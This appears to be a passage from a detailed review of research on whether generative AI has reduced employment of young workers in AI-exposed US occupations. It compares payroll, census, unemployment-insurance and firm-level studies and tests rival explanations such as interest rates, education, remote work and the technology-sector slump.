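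Base pay has changed much less than employment. Hiring fewer new workers would by itself raise average pay, because new workers tend to earn less, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. But these figures would miss a cut in stock awards at a software company, for example, because base pay excludes bonuses, equity, commissions and overtime, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations.

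The dashboard's July 2026 release adds a breakdown by sex. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed quintile has fallen 4.5 percent a year among women aged 22 to 25, compared with 2.5 percent among men of that age. Over the latest year, young women's employment fell 5.4 percent in the most exposed quintile and 3.6 percent in the least exposed. The gap between these two groups of women therefore widened by about 2 points, compared with an average of nearly 6 points a year since November 2022. The corresponding gap among young men widened by about 4 points, compared with an average of about 5. The least exposed quintile is small, so one year's figures may not mean much, but they suggest that weak hiring of young women is no longer confined to exposed occupations.

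### Comparing the payroll records with national data

The gap is much smaller in the ACS, which samples the whole population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ACS with their ADP sample for 2022 to 2024, the latest ACS year they had. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the ACS, where the confidence interval includes zero. When they restricted the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP's workers more closely, the gap was 1.9 points.

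| Sector | Gap in the ADP sample (points) | Gap in the ACS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where much of the concern about AI and junior jobs is focused. Their results differ most for education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

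The ADP and ACS results differ partly because professional, information and financial services make up 34 percent of young employment in the ADP sample but only 22 percent in the ACS. However, weighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS's employment shares reduces the overall gap only from about 13 points to 11, so most of the difference is within sectors.

The ACS may also understate the gap. Before publishing the 2024 data, the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered how many people each respondent represents. The change reduced the weight of young workers in less exposed occupations more than that of others, making employment in those occupations appear to grow more slowly. Counting respondents without weights widens the ACS gap from 1.9 to 4.2 points. In education, health and public administration, it cuts the surplus from 24.5 to 11.2 points. Even then, the overall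 ACS gap is about a third of ADP's.

Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few employers with fewer than ten workers. A young programmer who joins a new startup counts as employed in the ACS but is missing from the payroll sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they include ADP clients that enter or leave the data, but ADP's clients may not represent new businesses well. For now, the 19 percent shortfall is better read as a finding about the firms in the sample than as an estimate for all young Americans.

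In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used the Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which have much broader coverage than the payroll data. The Bureau builds them from the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics records, which don't include occupations, so Tucker compared age groups in more and less exposed industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker found fewer young people entering entry-level jobs, with the same general pattern by age and exposure as in the payroll data. The pattern is therefore unlikely to exist only among ADP's clients, but an industry comparison cannot confirm the size of a gap between occupations.

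### Job finding, layoffs and unemployment

Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a smaller decline in CPS data in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026). They divided occupations into thirds by exposure and averaged the data over 12 months to reduce noise. For workers aged 20 to 24, the employment share of the most exposed third fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other age and exposure groups rose or held roughly steady.

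Atkinson and Yamco also followed people into and out of work and found no increase in exposed young workers moving from employment to unemployment. Unemployed young people from exposed occupations found jobs at about the same rate as other groups. The change was among young people entering the labor force. The rate at which they found work in the most exposed occupations within their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023, while the rate for the least exposed occupations held steady.

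Even if everyone affected had become unemployed, this decline would have raised the national unemployment rate by only about 0.1 points. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9 percent of the labor force, and 9 percent of a 0.9-point decline is about 0.08 points.

Later research from other regional Federal Reserve banks finds effects on unemployed people too. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, finds that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers. These workers are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026), from the Richmond Fed, also finds that job finding fell more among workers from highly exposed occupations. The fall was largest for people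 with stable work histories, so the difficulty extends beyond beginners. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline in job finding since mid-2023, so a general slowdown in hiring is affecting both groups.

The choice of exposure score can change the result for unemployment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, uses an older score by Felten, Raj and Seamans that is not specific to LLMs. By that measure, unemployment since 2022 has risen 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.85 in the least exposed. These figures cover all ages, so they conflict with Kaymak's broader finding but not with the one about young workers.

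Unemployment insurance claims are a more direct check on layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches claims in the state to the AI exposure of each claimant's occupation. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. In September, the three-month average of new claims from occupations with high potential exposure was about 49,900, down 4.4 percent from the month before. For occupations with high exposure based on observed AI usage, the average was about 65,300, down 9.1 percent.

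The tracker does show that claims rose after ChatGPT's release and remained elevated among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Some exposed workers in California have therefore lost jobs, even if reduced hiring explains the national pattern. Claims are a poor measure of unemployment among new graduates, who usually have not earned enough to qualify for benefits.

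Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to measure unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in school. This group's unemployment rate is normally nearly 2 percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking as unemployed raised the rate by nearly 2 points, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

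Their result is evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but does not rule out a gradual decline. If employers had already cut entry-level hiring in 2023, 2024 and 2025, the earlier summers would include much of the effect. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, since many work in exposed jobs such as customer service. The samples are also modest. If each summer's sample contained 1,000 graduates in the labor force with 8 percent unemployed, the unemployment rate would have to be about 1.9 points above the four-year average for the difference to be statistically significant.

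Other evidence suggests that graduates face a harder job market than they did a few years ago. SIEPR cites New York Fed figures that put recent graduates' unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Dallas Fed, September), attributes part of the weakness to AI reducing demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

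Employment in exposed occupations can fall while unemployment among young people stays steady. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 500 work in exposed occupations, 350 work in less exposed ones, 50 are unemployed and 100 are neither working nor looking. The unemployment rate is 50 out of 900, or 5.6 percent. If employment falls 11 percent in the exposed occupations and rises 10 percent in the less exposed ones, as in the Stanford study, the two groups then have 445 and 385 workers, and total employment falls by only 20. If those 20 people go to graduate school, the unemployment rate is 50 out of 880, or 5.7 percent. If they all look for work instead, it rises to 70 out of 900, or 7.8 percent.

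Fairlie and Wu's broader measure makes it less likely that many graduates want a job but have given up looking. But it would not detect graduates who stayed in school or took less exposed work. The Census Bureau found that more graduates from the most exposed majors now enter lower-paying sectors, which suggests that some have taken less exposed work.

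## Testing other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides how much of the work AI can do. Most are office jobs, they employ more graduates, and people can often do them from home. Any such difference is a confounder if it could produce the same employment gap without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their payroll results descriptive, not causal, but they tested several confounders by adding controls. The control for education, for example, compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones that employ a similar share of graduates. The table shows how many percentage points employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile fell behind that in the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026.

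| Characteristic held constant | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote job ads together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

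All the estimates are significant at the 1 percent level except those that control for degrees.

### Timing

If AI caused the gap, it should have opened after firms began using AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen earlier. They used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each broad occupation group was claiming benefits. This risk is normally lower in exposed occupations, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk rose before ChatGPT came out and then levelled off, whereas growing displacement by AI should have pushed it higher. An earlier AI tool probably wasn't the cause. GitHub Copilot became publicly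 available in June 2022, but it suggests computer code, and the risk also rose in legal and office support work.

Part of that rise was probably a return to normal, since the risk was unusually low in early 2022 and later settled near its pre-pandemic level. The insurance records leave out most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Compared with earlier classes at the same stage, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in the most exposed tenth of jobs. This shortfall began before ChatGPT. Recent classes were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates.

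Job advertisements show a similar early decline. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares occupations that score at least 0.2 on Anthropic's observed exposure measure with the rest. Postings in the exposed group began falling behind before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stabilised after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved broadly in parallel. But the Burning Glass Institute's figures to mid-2026 show a lower entry-level share in industries that use AI widely, so the parallel movement may not have lasted.

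Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the most and least exposed occupations were on different paths before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The fall had roughly reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. A correction after the pandemic should have ended in late 2022. The continued fall is therefore a good argument against a simple correction, but it doesn't rule out another cause that took hold in 2022 and lasted.

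AI is also a poor explanation for the first months of the decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, point out that nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a version of ChatGPT with data protections for companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of large US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services.

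In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare workers within the same firm and find that the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other factors. AI could still explain the later decline, although the within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile is weaker in their August revision.

### Interest rates

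Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, which sells AI models, think interest rates are the main cause of the gap. The Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of rate increases in four decades in March 2022, and job postings for the most exposed quintile peaked that March and April. They argue that information, finance, and professional and technical services are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed quintile, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than those for less-exposed ones in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

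If interest rates explain the gap, it should shrink in comparisons between occupations that are equally sensitive to them. The Stanford estimate hardly changes, from 17.9 points without this control to 17.8 with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little AI exposure.

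However, their control may miss the effect that Iscenko and Curto Millet have in mind. The control comes from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how earlier changes in monetary policy affected employment in different occupations. The study's estimates mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software or consulting firms. They also do not distinguish young workers from older ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to support the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. But the study predates ChatGPT, and the tasks that were easy to automate then are not necessarily the ones that LLMs can do.

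Frank and colleagues tested interest rates differently, by letting the relationship between exposure and unemployment risk vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. Exposure appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release without this adjustment, but once it is included, the terms for that effect explain less than an additional 0.1 percent of the variation in unemployment risk and are not statistically significant. This shows how easily the effects of something else can look like effects of AI in a study that starts in November 2022. The result is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because any influence that grew during 2022 and persisted would have followed a similar path.

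The gap among young workers kept widening through mid-2026, while interest rates levelled off and then fell. Monetary policy affects hiring with a delay, but interest rates become less plausible as the main explanation the longer the gap grows.

### Education

Controlling for education changes the Stanford estimate the most, halving it from about 18 points to 9. Among firms with records since 2021, the estimate falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

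Education could be a confounder because graduate occupations tend to be exposed to AI. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or employers may have needed fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Either would reduce young people's employment in these occupations, and the smaller estimate would then be closer to the truth.

But education could also be the route by which AI affects employment. LLMs are good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so AI may reduce hiring in an occupation because the work relies on a degree. If AI cut junior hiring by a fifth in every graduate occupation and had no effect elsewhere, a comparison between occupations with the same share of graduates would find no gap, even though AI had caused the entire decline. Controlling for education would then remove the effect that the researchers want to measure, and the larger estimate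 would be better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two estimates as a range.

Their breakdown by education supports both readings. In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. Frank and colleagues see this kind of result as a sign of a weak market for graduates in general. But in occupations where at most 30 percent have degrees, employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed, which a problem specific to graduates can't easily explain. Few direct comparisons are possible, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates.

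Frank and colleagues also tested whether AI has made exposed skills less valuable. They matched graduates to course syllabuses and measured how closely the teaching covered tasks that LLMs can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of more exposed courses found work slightly faster than others, and earned slightly more if they entered highly exposed occupations. This is some evidence that AI has not devalued what universities teach, but the effects are small, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways the syllabuses do not show.

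### Remote work

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, set out the argument in a model where a junior worker's value to a firm is

V<sub>J</sub> = (π + λV<sub>S</sub>) / (r + λ + δ).

Suppose a junior's yearly output minus wages and supervision costs (π) is $5,000, a senior worker is worth $100,000 (V<sub>S</sub>), the interest rate (r) is 5 percent, and juniors leave at a rate of 15 percent a year (δ). If juniors become senior at a rate of 30 percent a year (λ), a junior is worth $70,000. If remote work slows learning and λ falls to 20 percent, that value drops to $62,500. A firm that finds juniors and seniors equally costly to recruit would then reduce the junior share of its hires from 41 to 38 percent.

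Lambert and Schindler tested whether remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring, using 243 million hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When they examined AI exposure alone, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of hires after 2022. When they added remote work, the AI effect shrank to 0.41 points, while the remote-work effect fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. At firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, the junior share of hires later fell by about a percentage point more than at firms with a similar mix of occupations.

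Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the joint test on ADP payroll records and got the opposite result. By 2025, an increase of one standard deviation in AI exposure was associated with a 1.52-point fall in the junior share of hires, while the same increase in remote work was associated with a 0.59-point rise. The two studies define juniors differently. Lambert and Schindler use a seniority rating based on job titles and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. A 24-year-old hired as a "senior analyst" could count as junior by age but not by seniority rating. The data sources also differ, and neither study establishes which difference matters more.

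The replication has its own weakness, which is that the size of its estimated effect depends heavily on the base year. It measures changes from 2019, but the junior share in exposed occupations had already risen by 0.59 points relative to other occupations between 2018 and 2019. Measured from 2018, the AI effect in 2025 would still be a decline, but of 0.93 points instead of 1.52.

Remote work appears to explain less of the gap in the Stanford employment figures. Controlling for it reduces the 18-point gap to between 15 and 17 points, depending on the measure. Young people's employment has also grown more slowly in exposed occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the payroll data, though it may explain much of the decline in junior hiring on LinkedIn.

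Remote work and AI may also have acted together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into machine-readable form. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect, just as controlling for education might.

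### Technology hiring and the 2022 tax change

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, US tax law also required firms to deduct domestic research spending, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. A company that spent all its revenue on developers could therefore owe tax despite making no profit. Frank and colleagues list the tax change as a possible cause of weaker hiring but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

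If either explanation were right, the gap should be much smaller outside technology. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap among young workers of 19.3 points in the full sample, 19.0 points when they exclude computer occupations, and 16.6 points when they exclude technology firms. Problems specific to the technology industry therefore account for only a small part of the overall gap, although they could explain much of the fall among young programmers.

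In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) look directly at programmers, using CPS data on workers of all ages in occupations that rely heavily on programming. To separate a slump in the technology sector from a change in demand for programmers, they calculated how employment would have grown if programmers had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. For example, if 40 percent of programmers work in an industry that grows 5 percent and the rest work in industries that grow 1 percent, programmer employment should grow 2.6 percent. If it grows less, something has reduced demand for programmers within industries.

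After this adjustment, Crane and Soto find that programmers' employment has grown about 3 percent a year more slowly since ChatGPT, though it is still growing. A general slump in technology cannot explain the slowdown. The result is consistent with AI reducing demand for programmers, but it could also reflect firms having hired too many programmers in particular, or a tax change that made developers more expensive. Their method would attribute any of these effects to the occupation, so it doesn't separate them from the effect of AI.

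### A general slowdown in hiring

A hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group, workers aged 22 to 25, even if firms treat every applicant alike, because workers keep turning 26. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, the youngest group shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

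That explains a gap between young and old workers, but not between exposed and less exposed occupations. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, a 2026 post by William Rodgers and A. L. Kassens for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, extends the explanation to the second gap. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the argument, exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and the young age group depends more on new hiring. If an exposed occupation has to replace 40 percent of its young workers each year, cutting hiring by a tenth shrinks the group by 4 percent. If a less exposed occupation has to hire only 25 percent, because many of its workers started at 18 and age into the group, the same cut shrinks it by 2.5 percent.

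If a general slowdown explained the gap, there should be little or no gap where exposed and less exposed jobs recruit at similar ages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the sample for that age group is small and volatile. They also find that firms have cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep their numbers steady. A general slowdown has probably widened the gap, but on this evidence it is not the whole explanation.

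### Movement between the groups

Workers who move from more exposed to less exposed occupations widen the gap, and no control can correct for this. In the Stanford figures, employment in the three less exposed quintiles grew by 10 percent. It would have grown by nearly 15 percent if everyone missing from the two most exposed quintiles had moved there, so such moves could in principle account for all of the actual growth. In that extreme case, the gap without any moves would have been about 11 points instead of 21.

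### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Some economists avoid exposure scores by comparing workplaces that use AI with those that do not. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to individual workers' administrative records. According to Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet call the estimates "precise zeros" and add that workplaces that adopted AI did not create or destroy jobs at an unusual rate. Employment of early-career workers did fall in exposed Danish occupations, but AI adoption did not explain the decline.

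According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of the Danish research still finds no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly everyone in workplaces that support chatbots now uses them. It also finds that users and non-users already had different wages before ChatGPT, so simply comparing their pay would have made an old difference look like an effect of AI.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a US-based study, shows how much this problem can distort results for jobs. It examined 5,425 large firms, 62 percent of them headquartered in the United States. All were customers of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells tools for managing code. Raymond works at MIT and Dillon at Microsoft Research. In a simple comparison, employment of software engineers rose 1.8 percent after a firm adopted GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. But adopters were already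 expanding their engineering teams, so the increase may have had nothing to do with AI.

Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates on which firms were due to review their existing GitHub contracts, which were set before the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. A review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot. Within a year of a review, Copilot adoption was 19.3 percentage points higher and hiring of technical workers was about 8 percent lower. If adoption caused the entire fall, hiring dropped by about 36 percent at the roughly one-fifth of firms where the reviews changed adoption (0.087 / 0.193 = 0.45 on a logarithmic scale). Departures did not change detectably. Hiring of junior software engineers fell 45 percent, while hiring of juniors who maintain systems and infrastructure did not change.

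This design handles the confounders better than a comparison of occupations does, since interest rates and tax changes should not depend on when a firm's contract comes up for review. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3 percent fall to a 65 percent fall. The estimate also assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot. If some firms review their staffing budgets at the same time as their software contracts, the budget reviews could have caused part of the fall.

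Both studies may be right, since a fall in hiring of programmers at large software-intensive firms could have little effect on Danish workers' average earnings. Neither study measures the effect on employment across the whole economy. If an AI-using firm wins customers from a competitor that then cuts staff, comparing the two firms makes adoption look better for jobs than it is. If the competitor instead hires workers the AI-using firm no longer needs, the comparison makes adoption look worse than it is.
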